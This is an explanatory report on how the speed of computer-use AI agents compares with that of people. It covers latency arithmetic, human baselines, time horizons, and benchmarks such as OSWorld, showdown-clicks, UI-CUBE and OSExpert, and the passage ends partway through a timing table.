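# AI agents that operate computers at many times human speed: claims, evidence and how to assess them

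## What "faster than a person" can mean

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out tasks on a computer by reading the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes, often with command-line access too. A user might ask one to fill in a form, copy figures from an email into a spreadsheet, or change a setting. OpenAI released one, Operator, to paying US customers in January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the model behind Operator completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks on a working desktop, while people completed 72.4%. By July 2026 the best agents exceeded 85% on OSWorld-Verified, a later edition of the benchmark, according to the survey of earlier work in *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026).

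Speed is worth comparing once agents finish most of the tasks people give them. "Faster" can refer to the time needed for a single click, a finished task, or a result that somebody has checked and accepted. It can also refer to how much many copies of an agent produce in an hour. An agent can take much longer than a person to finish a task, even though many copies of it running at once produce much more per hour than that person.

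### The agent loop

The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, sends it screenshots, carries out its actions and manages its memory. The two work in a loop, and each pass is called a step. A step starts when the harness takes a screenshot and adds it to the model's input, next to the user's instruction and the record of earlier steps. The model reasons in writing about what to do next, then outputs an action, such as a click at a pair of screen coordinates or a string to type. The harness performs the action with a virtual mouse and keyboard, the program on screen responds, and the harness takes a new screenshot. The loop runs until the model reports that it has finished or needs the user, for example to enter login details.

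Screenshots are the most common input. Another is the accessibility tree, which *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) describes as a structured text list of the buttons, fields and menus on a page, with their names, roles and values. The list includes elements that are out of sight. Some harnesses combine the two inputs, or overlay numbered marks on a screenshot so that the model can pick an element by its number.

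One step can contain several actions. Anthropic's developer guide, *Computer use tool*, describes batch actions, in which the model returns a short sequence, such as a click, some typing and a request for a new screenshot, and the harness runs the items in order. Sample code in Microsoft's *Computerverwendung in Azure OpenAI (klassisch)* shows that OpenAI's tool also returns a list of actions. Comparing two agents by their step counts therefore requires knowing how much each one does per step.

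An agent can also bypass the screen and send software instructions as text, through a command line or a programming interface (API). One command can rename a thousand files, which would take thousands of clicks with a mouse. An agent that works through the screen, however, can use nearly all software made for people. In 2025 OpenAI made this the selling point of its agent, which needed no special interface to the operating system or the website.

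Current products combine the routes. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a 2026 guide, covers a built-in tool for clicks and keystrokes, custom tools built on existing automation software, and environments where the model works through code. In OpenAI's example of the code route, the model sends a Python script to operate the desktop or a JavaScript script to operate a browser. A claim that an agent "uses a computer" at some speed may therefore concern clicking, scripting or both, and the speed calculation differs a good deal between them.

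### What the clock can time

*Step latency* is the time one step takes, from reading the screen to finishing the action. It is easy to show in a video, but an agent with low step latency can still take longer to finish a task than a slower one if it takes forty steps where ten would do.

An agent's *completion time* on a task is the clock time from the instruction to its last action. The *speed ratio* is the human completion time divided by the agent's on the same task, so a value above 1 means that the agent is faster. The ratio is meaningful only for tasks that the agent completes, because a run that fails after ten seconds can have a high ratio without having done the task.

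*Throughput* is the number of tasks that all copies of an agent together finish per hour. Running more copies can raise it without making any single task finish sooner. *Time to an accepted result* is completion time plus the time people spend checking, correcting and redoing the work. People can easily spend longer on this than the agent spent on the task.

### The arithmetic of clicking

For an agent that clicks its way through a task, completion time follows from a short formula:

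completion time = number of steps × (model time + software response time)

Model time is the time the agent takes in each step to process the screen and produce an action. Software response time is the time the application takes to open the menu, load the page or save the file. A person's equivalent of model time is the time they take to look, think and move their hand.

Suppose a task takes 20 actions, one per step, and the application needs 0.7 seconds to respond to each. These figures are assumptions chosen to illustrate the mechanism.

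| Who does the task | Time added per action | Completion time | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.5 s | 44 s | 1 |
| Slow agent | 5 s | 114 s | 0.39 |
| Fast agent | 0.3 s | 20 s | 2.2 |
| Agent with no delay at all | 0 s | 14 s | 3.1 |

In the bottom row, an infinitely fast model performing the same 20 actions is only about three times as fast as the person, because the application still takes 14 seconds to respond. When both perform the same number of actions, the speed ratio cannot exceed 1 plus the person's added time divided by the software's response time. An application that responds in 0.1 seconds per action would raise this limit to 16, while a web page that takes 3 seconds would lower it to 1.5. Any claim that an agent clicks through ordinary software fifty times faster than a competent person should therefore prompt the question of how long the software took to respond.

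Even the 0.3 seconds is demanding. *Ultra Instinct*, an essay from the robotics company 1X, puts the wait for the first word of an answer at about half a second for large models and 0.2 to 0.4 seconds for smaller ones. That allows one or two decisions a second, while controlling human movement takes roughly ten. These are chatbot figures from 2025, and developers have since worked hard to reduce the delay at each step, but the figures give a sense of how little time 0.3 seconds leaves for a model to take in a full screen.

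The agents that researchers timed in 2025 ran far below the speed their computers would allow. Abhyankar and colleagues ran two leading open-source agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 OSWorld tasks and measured how long each step took. In S2, one model plans the next action, a smaller one turns the plan into screen coordinates, and another model call checks whether the action worked. Planning took 53% of the total time and checking took 34%. GTA1 generates several candidate actions in parallel and has a model judge them. Planning took 75% of its time and judging took 23%. Taking screenshots and carrying out actions took only 3.3% of the time for S2 and 1.1% for GTA1. If its model calls had taken no time, S2 would have finished in about one-thirtieth of the time.

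One of the tasks was to create a user account with access to a single folder. S2 completed it in 50 steps and more than 40 minutes, or about 48 seconds a step. At that pace, a faster model would greatly shorten the task, and the speed of the software hardly matters. For the fast agent in the table, the software already accounts for 70% of the time, so each further improvement to the model's speed saves less time.

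The formula makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that every step takes the same time. Abhyankar and colleagues found that late steps can take three times as long as early ones, because the harness sends the model the task's whole, growing history at each step. The second is that waiting and thinking never overlap, but a person watching a page load is often already looking for the next button.

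Measurements of people show that software affects how long a task takes, and that the number of steps is a poor measure of time even for humans. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that spans five operating systems, reports that its human participants needed an average of 67.5 steps and 201 seconds per task, or about 3 seconds a step overall. People took the most steps on macOS (89) but the least time (165 seconds). On Android they took the fewest steps (46) but needed 207 seconds. *OS-Omni* attributes the gap to feedback delays, application start-up, navigation and the need to inspect files and verify results.

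Batching actions can speed up an agent, but it can't get the agent past the ceiling. If the slow agent in the example returned five actions at a time, it would need four model calls instead of twenty, and its completion time would fall from 114 to 34 seconds, which is faster than the person. But the application would still have to respond twenty times, so batching alone cannot get below 14 seconds. To go faster, the agent has to use fewer actions, for instance with a keyboard shortcut in place of a chain of menus, or replace the clicks with code. A script that takes 10 seconds to write and 2 seconds to run would finish the job in 12 seconds, a speed ratio of 3.7, and the advantage grows with the number of repetitive actions the script replaces. Extra actions can also make a fast agent slower than the person. If it takes 50 actions where the person takes 20, it needs 50 seconds.

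The remaining way for an agent to outpace a person is to run several copies in parallel. Ten copies of the slow agent, each on its own machine and its own task, finish about 316 tasks an hour, while a person working without a break finishes 82. Throughput is almost four times the person's, although each task still takes the agent 114 seconds and the person 44. The higher throughput helps someone with a backlog of a thousand invoices, but not someone waiting for a single invoice.

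### How fast is a person?

The example gave the person 1.5 seconds per action, and every ratio in the table depends on that number. Researchers in human-computer interaction have estimated such times for decades. *The Keystroke-Level Model for User Performance Time with Interactive Systems* (Card, Moran and Newell, 1980) proposed breaking a task into elementary operations, giving each a standard time, and adding them up to predict how long an expert will take on a given system. The typical error is about 21%. Designers used the method to compare interfaces before they were built.

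The standard times have held up as a working convention. Kieras (1993), in *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times*, recommends these:

| Operation | Standard time |
|---|---|
| Keystroke, typical user (40 words a minute) | 0.28 s |
| Pointing at a target with the mouse | 1.1 s |
| Mouse click | 0.2 s |
| Moving a hand between mouse and keyboard | 0.4 s |
| Mental preparation | 1.2 s |

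Mental preparation means the short pause in which a user recalls a file name or finds an icon on the screen. The model doesn't cover problem solving, which takes longer. Pointing takes 0.8 to 1.5 seconds, depending on the target's distance and size. On these figures, clicking a button takes 1.3 seconds if the user knows where it is and 2.5 seconds if they have to find it first. The worked example therefore assumes a user who mostly knows where things are.

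The comparison also depends heavily on how practised the user is. Kieras estimates how long it takes to delete a file by dragging its icon to the trash can on an old Macintosh. The hand movements take 3.5 seconds for everybody. An experienced user adds two mental preparations, one to start the task and one to find the file, and finishes in 5.9 seconds. A new user adds seven, because they also have to find the trash can and the original window again, and they stop to check that each stage has worked. Kieras gives the new user's total as 12.6 seconds, although his own standard times add up to 11.9; both are about double the experienced user's time. An agent that deletes the file in 6 seconds is therefore about twice as fast as the new user but no faster than the experienced one.

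Typing speed varies more from person to person. Kieras puts an expert typist at 0.12 seconds a keystroke and someone unfamiliar with the keyboard at 1.2 seconds. A 60-character line would take the expert about 7 seconds, a typical user 17 and the novice 72. An agent's harness can insert the same line almost instantly, so on typing-heavy tasks the choice of human baseline can change the same agent's speed ratio by a factor of ten.

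A person's speed depends on method as well as skill. Deleting the file takes 4.8 seconds of physical movement through a menu and 2.66 seconds with a keyboard shortcut. A baseline in which people use the mouse for everything, perhaps because the experimenters told them to, will understate how fast a practised office worker can be.

The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. Ordinary staff are the right comparison for an agent meant to take over work they do now. An expert baseline suits a claim that agents outperform the best people, and a novice baseline suits a tool for people who would otherwise struggle with unfamiliar software. Readers have reason to object when a report gives a speed ratio without naming the baseline, or uses a novice's time to support a headline about "humans".

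The keystroke-level model only covers routine work by someone who already knows the method and makes no mistakes. For anything longer, researchers have to time people. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR asks them to work as quickly as possible and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that these figures probably overestimate how long an expert needs, because the contractors lack the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day. Overestimating the human time inflates any speed ratio calculated from it.

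### Why a time horizon is not a speed

METR collects these human times for a different purpose, which is to calculate a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A four-hour time horizon at 50% means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. It does not measure how long the model works or how fast, though it is easily misread that way.

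The calculation shows why. METR runs a model on many tasks and records which it completes. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, a logistic curve then relates the probability of success to the logarithm of the human completion time. One can write the curve as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a human expert needs for the task, b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. At t = h the fraction equals one half. The time the agent takes appears nowhere. Of two models with the same successes and failures, one might finish each task in five minutes and the other in two days, and both would have the same horizon, provided that the time limit on the runs allowed it.

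METR says its time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI spends on it. The horizon also doesn't measure throughput. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many copies of the AI could divide them up, so solving them all wouldn't lengthen the horizon.

METR gives only a rough comparison of how fast agents and people work. On the tasks they complete, agents are "typically several times faster than humans", largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go and look fewer things up. METR doesn't report exact times because they vary greatly with which company runs the model and how the agent is set up. Its tasks are also mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity work, where an agent can act through text and code, so the comparison doesn't apply to an agent that has to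 click through an office application.

For work on the screen, tasks that take people longer do tend to take agents more steps. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a successor to OSWorld built around long professional workflows, sorts its tasks by how long a skilled user would need. Agents took 150 steps or fewer on 20.8% of the tasks under half an hour, and on none of the tasks over two hours. But an agent's running time also depends on how long each step takes. According to *Desktop-Delta Bench*, the median *OSWorld 2.0* task takes a person about 1.6 hours and an agent about 318 tool calls. If each call is one step, an agent that takes 5.7 seconds a step, like the slow agent above, would need half an hour, about three times faster than the person. At 48 seconds a step, as in the 2025 account-creation run, it would need more than four hours. The best configuration completed only 20.6% of the tasks in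 full, so most of them have no agent completion time to compare with a person's.

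## Ace and other models built for fast clicking

In April 2025 the start-up General Agents released a research preview of Ace, a computer-use agent that uses the mouse and keyboard on the user's own desktop. The company claimed that Ace could perform many tasks "in superhuman time". SiliconANGLE's *Jeff Bezos' Project Prometheus reportedly acquires AI startup General Agents* (2025) describes demonstration videos in which Ace edited video, copied data between applications and booked accommodation. The launch page also listed some of Ace's failures. Two charts compared Ace with other models, one on click accuracy and the other on the time taken to predict clicks.

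### The test behind the charts

General Agents built its own test, *showdown-clicks* (2025), from 5,679 left clicks that people made while working on macOS computers in late 2024. The company released 557 of them. For each click, the model gets a screenshot and a written instruction and must predict where to click. The prediction counts as correct if it falls inside a box around the right button or field.

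| Model | Correct clicks (95% confidence interval) | Time to predict a click |
|---|---|---|
| Ace, medium | 77.6% (74.0–81.0) | 0.53 s |
| Ace, small | 72.9% (69.1–76.5) | 0.32 s |
| Operator | 64.3% (60.3–68.2) | 6.4 s |
| UI-TARS-72B | 54.4% (50.3–58.5) | 2.0 s |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.7% (49.6–57.8) | 9.7 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 24.8% (21.2–28.4) | 3.8 s |

The small Ace model answered about 20 times faster than Operator and 30 times faster than Claude, and it was right more often. Some of the speed gap may come from the servers, because General Agents ran Ace on its own service and reached Operator and Claude through their makers' public ones. The company warns that latency varies with demand, location and other factors it can't see. Claude also ran in a mode that makes it reason in writing before answering.

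Ace's results include no human times for comparison. Under the keystroke-level model, a person's click takes 1.3 to 2.5 seconds. Ace's takes 0.32 seconds, which is four to eight times faster, so "superhuman" is fair for the single decision of where to click. Over a whole task, the software's response time would reduce Ace's advantage to about 2.2 times human speed, like that of the fast agent in the earlier example, provided that every click was right.

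If the medium model gets 77.6% of clicks right and its errors are independent, it gets ten in a row right about 8% of the time. A working agent can notice a mistake and try again, so its actual success rate should be higher, but every retry adds a step. Hugging Face's *ScreenSuite*, a collection of 13 benchmarks, lists showdown-clicks under single-step actions, separately from multi-step tests such as OSWorld. In huerne's Hacker News thread *Ace*, one commenter asked how Ace did on OSWorld and another asked what made it so fast, but neither got an answer there.

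The rivals' accuracy also depends on how the tester prompts them. In *computer use evals are a mess*, the blogger andersonbcdefg reports running the test on the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. It scored 50%, twice what General Agents had measured for the much larger 72-billion-parameter version. General Agents' prompt had also offered the model actions such as scrolling, dragging and waiting, while the blogger's prompt allowed only a click and asked for it in a format that suited the model. Ace's lead in accuracy may therefore be smaller than the chart shows.

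Scoring by boxes causes a different error, because a click outside the box can still work. For example, clicking a form field's label often activates the field. In *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026), researchers carried out the rejected clicks of three other models in two live web applications. About one in five had the right effect in the first application and one in three in the second. Box-based tests therefore tend to understate every model's accuracy, including Ace's.

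### Learning from recordings

Sherjil Ozair, a founder of General Agents, explained the training in huerne's thread. Staff recorded their screens together with their mouse and keyboard events, and the company turned the recordings into data for behaviour cloning. In behaviour cloning, a model learns to predict what a person did next. Every moment of a recording supplies an example, made up of what was on the screen, what the person was trying to do and which action they took. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. *Less is More* (2025) writes the quantity to minimise as

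L(θ) = −Σ log π(a | o, H, G)

where π is the probability that the model with parameters θ assigns to the person's action a, given the current screenshot o, the history of earlier steps H and the goal G. The sum runs over all recorded steps.

General Agents said it had trained Ace on more than a million tasks. The method needs no access to a program's code, and Ozair offered to train custom versions for companies' in-house software. But the model also learns the unnecessary steps people take, and its training data has few examples of how to recover from the kinds of mistakes it makes, because practised users rarely make them.

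Recordings contain actions but no written reasoning, so they suit a model that acts straight away. Most agents write out some reasoning before they act. *Mobile-Agent-v3* (2025) describes a typical one, GUI-Owl, which has to produce its reasoning and a summary of the step along with each action. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token normally needs its own pass through the model. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, 300 tokens of reasoning take 3 seconds, while a click with its coordinates might take 15 tokens, or 0.15 seconds. An answer in 0.32 seconds therefore leaves hardly any time for written reasoning. Without it, the model has no text in which to plan ahead or work out why the last click failed.

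Citing Wired, SiliconANGLE reported in November 2025 that Project Prometheus, an AI company that Jeff Bezos leads with Vik Bajaj, had acquired General Agents, probably in June 2025. Prometheus hired a handful of its staff, including Ozair and his co-founder William Guss. According to Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026), Prometheus had about 150 employees by June 2026 and was building tools to help engineers design and prototype products faster.

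### Other ways to shorten a step

A developer can keep the written reasoning and save time elsewhere. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) measured where Agent S3, a successor to the S2 agent, spends its time running on an open model with 27 billion parameters. In multi-step tasks, an average turn included 15.3 seconds of generating text, 6.9 of reflection, 2.5 of processing the input and 1.8 of locating the target on the screen.

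Doubling the speed of text generation would save almost 8 seconds of that turn. Faster chips can help, and so can speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The standard form doesn't make the answers worse, but it uses extra computing power and saves little time when the large model rejects most of the drafted tokens.

Leaving out model calls can save more time. *One Step, Four Clocks* introduces Chronotope, an agent that avoids S3's repeated calls for reflection and for locating targets. In 100 paired trials on the same model, Chronotope took 85.5% less time than S3, making it about seven times faster. However, an agent that checks its work less often may continue for longer after a failed click.

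Smaller models need less computation per token, but they are worse at hitting small targets. The smallest of the three models in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), with 9 billion parameters, scores 72.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a clicking test that uses professional software. On narrow targets it scores 53.4%, compared with 85.2% for the middle model and 92.1% for the largest. *Seg2Click* (2026) shows the same pattern with the training method held fixed. Increasing model size from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters added 13.9 percentage points on targets that fill at most 0.01% of the screenshot, but 4.6 points on the largest targets. On a full-HD screen, 0.01% is a square about 14 pixels wide, roughly the size of a small toolbar icon.

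Model size alone doesn't determine speed. *WebSight* (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on showdown-clicks. The model scored 58.8% and took 2.8 seconds per click, which is slower than the 72-billion-parameter UI-TARS in General Agents' table. *WebSight* calls Operator the best published system on the test and doesn't include Ace in its comparison.

*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a small model handles routine steps and a large one takes over when there are signs of trouble. This works only if the system recognises those signs in time, and a small model that is confidently wrong may never trigger the switch.

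When one model call covers several actions, the agent needs fewer rounds of the loop. *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes ActionEngine, a system that turns recurring tasks into executable programs. ActionEngine cut the cost from $0.71 to $0.06 but reduced the time only from 237.5 to 118.3 seconds, presumably because the software on the screen still needed time to respond. *Agent JIT Compilation for Latency-Optimizing Web Agent Planning and Scheduling* (2026) also translates tasks into code. It reports a 10.4-fold speed-up over Browser-Use, an open-source web agent, and a 2.4-fold speed-up over OpenAI's computer-use model, with higher accuracy in both comparisons. These ratios compare agents with each other, so they don't show whether any of them is faster than a person.

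Running several actions at once is risky because the screen may change between them. If an unexpected dialog box opens after the second of five clicks, the other three may land in the wrong place. The JIT system guards against this by enforcing conditions that must hold while the program runs.

Some of the delay in a step comes from the harness. *cua-speedrun* (2026) timed two test environments and found that both wait a fixed two seconds after every action. In OSWorld's environment, a click took 2.5 seconds: 2 seconds of waiting, 0.2 for the action and 0.3 for the new screenshot. With that delay, the small Ace model would need about 2.8 seconds per step and Operator 8.9, so Ace's lead would shrink from twentyfold to about threefold. Removing the wait is easy, but the agent may then act on a half-loaded page and click a button that is about to move.

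Using smaller or fewer screenshots reduces the input the model has to process. *Less is More* tested this with a 2-billion-parameter model on recorded phone tasks. Given the current screenshot and a text record of the last four actions, the model chose the right action 66.0% of the time. Adding the last four screenshots raised this to 69.0% but took more than four times the computation. Removing irrelevant elements from the current screenshot instead raised it to 68.8% without adding to the model's computation, though this requires identifying those elements beforehand. *AQuaUI* (2026) uses fewer tokens per screenshot by dividing the image into squares whose size depends on the content. Any coarser image risks making small text and icons unreadable.

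A server can process input faster by storing its intermediate results for the part that hasn't changed since the previous step and processing only what is new. If the harness alters earlier input, for example by deleting old screenshots to save space, the server has to reprocess everything from the first change onward. Trimming the history can therefore reduce the time saved by reusing it.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) describes a system that takes reuse further by finding the stored request most similar to the new one and serving its prepared actions. This cuts response times by orders of magnitude, but two requests with similar wording may need different actions. The study also suggests that few developers urgently need more speed. Among the deployed agents of all kinds in its survey, latency was a critical problem for 14.8% and less than ideal but good enough for 59.3%.

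### Google's latency claim

In October 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model for controlling web browsers, and claimed that it offered leading quality "at the lowest latency". The chart in Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) shows over 70% accuracy and a latency of about 225 seconds on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. The 225 seconds must refer to a whole task, so it isn't comparable with Ace's 324 milliseconds for a single click. Gadgetbyte Nepal's *Google thinks web browsing should be left up to AI* confused the units and gave the latency as 225 milliseconds, which would make a whole task quicker than one of Ace's clicks.

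Browserbase, a company that runs browsers in the cloud for AI agents, made the measurements. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025), Browserbase used the same platform and prompts for the Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, and people judged the results. This is a fairer comparison than General Agents' chart, although Browserbase's *Training & evaluating browser agents* says the company also helped Google train the model. VentureBeat's *Google's AI can now surf the web for you* lists accuracy in Browserbase's run as 65.7% for Gemini, 61.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 44.3% for OpenAI's agent. Google DeepMind reports 69.0% for Gemini in its own run.

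"Lowest" here means lower than other models. Google sped up its demonstration videos threefold, and Browserbase wrote that models would "soon" operate a browser faster than a human can, which implies that they didn't yet. In June 2026 Google built computer use into its general-purpose model Gemini 3.5 Flash. *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* (Quiros, 2026) gives no latency figure.

### Acting on continuous video

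Ace and Gemini choose their actions from screenshots, while FDM-1, a model from the San Francisco company Standard Intelligence, uses video of the screen at 30 frames a second. Its training extends behaviour cloning to screen recordings that don't include what the user pressed. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes how the company first trained a labelling model on 40,000 hours of labelled recordings to infer actions from changes on the screen. If a "K" appears in a text field, for example, someone probably pressed the K key. The company used the labelling model to label a collection of 11 million hours of video, then trained FDM-1 on part of that collection to predict the next action.

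FDM-1 outputs key presses, scrolling and small mouse movements without writing any reasoning first. Standard Intelligence reports 11 milliseconds from screen capture to action, about a thirtieth of the small Ace model's prediction time. It attributes this to a better link between the model and the computers it controls, for instance by placing both in the same cloud region, but doesn't make clear whether the figure includes the model's own computing time. To keep up with 30 frames a second, the model can spend at most 33 milliseconds on each frame.

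FDM-1 makes thirty decisions a second, but it moves the pointer only a little in each frame, so reaching a button can take many frames. A model that learns to copy people frame by frame may also copy their pace, including their pauses. In its own tests, the company covered skills such as typing, hitting targets and computer-aided design, but reported no completion times or human baseline. The clearer benefit of video is that the model can respond while something is moving. After training on less than an hour of extra driving data, FDM-1 steered a real car around a block in San Francisco through a web interface. An agent that waits six seconds between screenshots would react too slowly to stay on the road.

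## Short desktop tasks timed against people

Neither General Agents nor Standard Intelligence timed a person doing the work its model did. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 compared agents with people on short tasks such as changing a setting, filtering a table or editing an image. Two counted steps and two measured time. The agents were slower in almost every timed comparison, but how much slower depends on who the people were and whether the study included failed runs.

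### OSWorld and its human score

OSWorld's 369 tasks run on a real desktop with ordinary programs, such as the Chromium browser, the GIMP image editor, the LibreOffice office suite and the Thunderbird mail client. A task can begin partway through a job, such as with a picture already open, and a script checks the result. Epoch AI notes that most tasks need fewer than ten clicks, text entries or keyboard commands and would take a person only a few minutes. The median task takes six steps, and one task of that length is to fill the background layer of an open image with green. Much longer tasks are rare, such as the 104-step task of grading multiple-choice exams and entering the data in a spreadsheet.

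The human success rate of 72.36% comes from *OSWorld* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark. Computer science students with basic software skills attempted every task, without having seen the tasks or the software before. By comparison, people scored 88% on a set of purely web-based tasks.

The students' 72% describes capable people on a first attempt, and someone who edits images in GIMP every day would presumably do better. It also comes from the original edition of the benchmark. According to XLANG Lab's project page, *OSWorld*, the maintainers fixed examples that users had reported and released the result as OSWorld-Verified on 28 July 2025. An agent's 85% on OSWorld-Verified and the students' 72% are therefore scores from different editions, and neither measures how long the tasks took.

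### Counting unnecessary steps

Abhyankar and colleagues found that model calls take up nearly all of an agent's time. To check how many of the agent's steps were necessary, they also built OSWorld-Human, a list of the shortest route they could find through each of the 369 tasks.

Two computer science graduate students wrote out a sequence of clicks and keystrokes for each OSWorld task. Many of the tasks come from questions on online forums, and where an answer there gave a solution, the students translated it into a sequence. They worked out the rest themselves. They allowed keyboard shortcuts, but allowed scripts only in operating-system tasks or where the original solution used one. Each student checked the other's sequences. They then ran every sequence in OSWorld's virtual machine and confirmed that the result passed the benchmark's check.

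Each route is recorded in two forms. The single-action form counts every click and every typed string as a step. The grouped form counts several actions as one step if a person could do them all from the same view of the screen, such as clicking a text field, typing and pressing Enter. Grouping shortens the average route in the LibreOffice spreadsheet program from 13.6 steps to 5.9, because most of the work happens on one sheet. In Chrome, where clicks more often change what is on the screen, the average falls only from 6.8 to 5.0.

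To combine success and efficiency in one number, Abhyankar and colleagues proposed the Weighted Efficiency Score. For n tasks, its main part is

WES⁺ = (1/n) Σ rₜ × (expected steps / actual steps)

where rₜ is 1 if the agent completes task t and 0 if it fails. The expected steps are those of the human route. An agent that needs 20 steps for a 10-step task earns half a point for it. The formula as published leaves out the division by n, but the stated range of 0 to 1 requires it. A separate score, WES⁻, penalises failed runs by the share of the permitted steps that they used up, so an agent that fails quickly loses less than one that carries on to the limit.

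The four agents with the highest success rates scored as follows:

| Agent | Success rate | WES⁺, single actions | WES⁺, grouped actions | Success rate ÷ single-action score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 42.5% | 23.7% | 14.3% | 1.8 |
| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 | 41.4% | 28.2% | 17.4% | 1.5 |
| InfantAgent | 35.3% | 13.3% | 8.2% | 2.7 |
| Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 | 34.5% | 20.0% | 11.4% | 1.7 |

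The study's introduction combines figures from two different agents when it describes the best agent as falling from 42.5% to 17.4%. UI-TARS-1.5 fell from 42.5% to 14.3%, and Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 fell from 41.4% to 17.4%.

The last column estimates the ratio of steps taken to steps needed on the tasks each agent completed. It closely matches the headline finding that leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. Averaging efficiencies instead of step ratios keeps the estimate low. For example, if an agent takes the minimum number of steps on one task and five times the minimum on another, its efficiencies are 1 and 0.2. These average 0.6, which gives an estimate of about 1.7, while the average of the two step ratios is 3.

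A revised version of the study raises the range from 1.5–2.4 to 2.7–4.3. The range rose because Abhyankar and colleagues shortened the human routes and added a penalty for failed runs to the score, not because the agents had become less efficient. Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 still completed 41.4% of the tasks, but its score fell to 15.6% for single actions and 9.6% for grouped ones. Dividing 41.4 by those scores gives 2.7 and 4.3. Because the new score also reflects failures, the older range is the better guide to the extra steps agents take on completed tasks.

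Extra steps lengthen a task more than proportionally, because the history grows with each step and late steps take up to three times as long as early ones. Processing that history takes up most of the time in planning and checking calls. Calls to the smaller model that finds screen coordinates stay short because it receives only the current screenshot and always answers with 12 tokens.

If step time rises evenly from 1 unit at the first step to 3 units at the fiftieth, all 50 steps take 100 units and the first 25 take about 37. Halving the number of steps would then save about 63% of the time.

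The agent's input also affects how many steps it takes. Abhyankar and colleagues tried different inputs on one task per application. In GIMP, the agent needed 49 steps with screenshots alone, 17 with the accessibility tree added, and 12 with numbered marks as well. In LibreOffice Writer, adding the tree raised the count from 21 to the limit of 50, while adding both the tree and the marks lowered it to 16. Generating the tree also took 3 to 26 seconds each time. These results show that the same agent can need three or four times as many steps with a different input, but one task per application is too few to establish which input is best for a given program.

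In *UI-CUBE*, Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues (2025) counted steps on tasks modelled on office work. They work for the automation company UiPath, and three of the five configurations they tested are versions of UiPath's own agent. The 136 simple tasks involve controls such as date pickers, drop-down lists and forms. The 90 complex ones involve copying data between documents, applying business rules, or working in imitations of business software such as Salesforce and SAP. The people they compared with the agents had never used the applications.

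| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human success rate | 97.9% | 61.2% |
| Average human time | 10.7 s | 149.2 s |
| Average human steps | 5.6 | 41.4 |
| Agents' success rates | 66.7–84.8% | 9.5–19.4% |
| Agent steps ÷ human steps | 1.5–3.3 | 1.2–2.1 |

The step ratios come from runs on a full-HD screen, but the agents' success rates are averages over three screen resolutions. The two agents with a ratio of 1.2 completed only 13% and 16% of the complex tasks at full HD, probably the easier ones, so the last row doesn't show that agents are more efficient on complex work. The human figures for complex tasks are also less reliable because some tasks required people to type their answers by hand in JSON, a strict data format meant for software, and a single slip could fail the whole task.

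The errors that Cristescu and colleagues describe help explain the agents' extra steps. Agents often fail to identify what an unlabelled icon does. When a task repeats a procedure for many items, they lose track of which items they have finished and redo some. They sometimes keep scrolling down when the content they need is further up.

*UI-CUBE* includes no agent times, so its results don't yield a speed ratio, but they show how fast an agent would have to be to match these people. On simple tasks, an agent that took 1.5 times as many steps as a person would have 1.3 seconds per step, including the software's response time. If it took 3.3 times as many steps, it would have 0.6 seconds per step. On complex tasks, it would have 3.0 seconds per step if it took 1.2 times as many steps as a person, and 1.7 seconds if it took 2.1 times as many.

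Real agents can far exceed those limits, and reducing the number of steps can make them slower. *Agent Alpha* (2026) introduces an agent that uses tree search, exploring several continuations before choosing one. The paper compares it with Agent S3 on OSWorld, with both agents using the model GPT-5 mini. Agent Alpha completed 64.3% of tasks to S3's 54.3%, and averaged 8.0 steps to S3's 8.9. But it took 1,117 seconds per task, while S3 took 313. That is about 140 seconds per step, four times S3's 35. An efficiency score based only on steps would therefore rank Agent Alpha above S3, even though it took more than three times as long per task.

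### Agents and people on the clock

*OSExpert* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) timed people and agents on 113 tasks. Some are long jobs in GIMP and LibreOffice that combine several functions. Others require precise movements, such as tracing an object's outline or selecting an exact piece of text. The rest use interfaces that agents have rarely or never seen, namely Tableau, a program for charting data, and MiniWord, a text editor that the researchers designed with an unusual layout.

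The human experts knew the tasks and had practised them beforehand. Most tasks took an expert fewer than 10 steps, and the longest took 14. The agents could take up to 30. The average times, in seconds, include failed runs:

| Tasks | Human expert | Qwen3-VL-8B | Agent S3 with GPT-5 | OSExpert agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIMP, long jobs | 18 | 139 | 998 | 32 |
| LibreOffice, long jobs | 25 | 136 | 1,231 | 29 |
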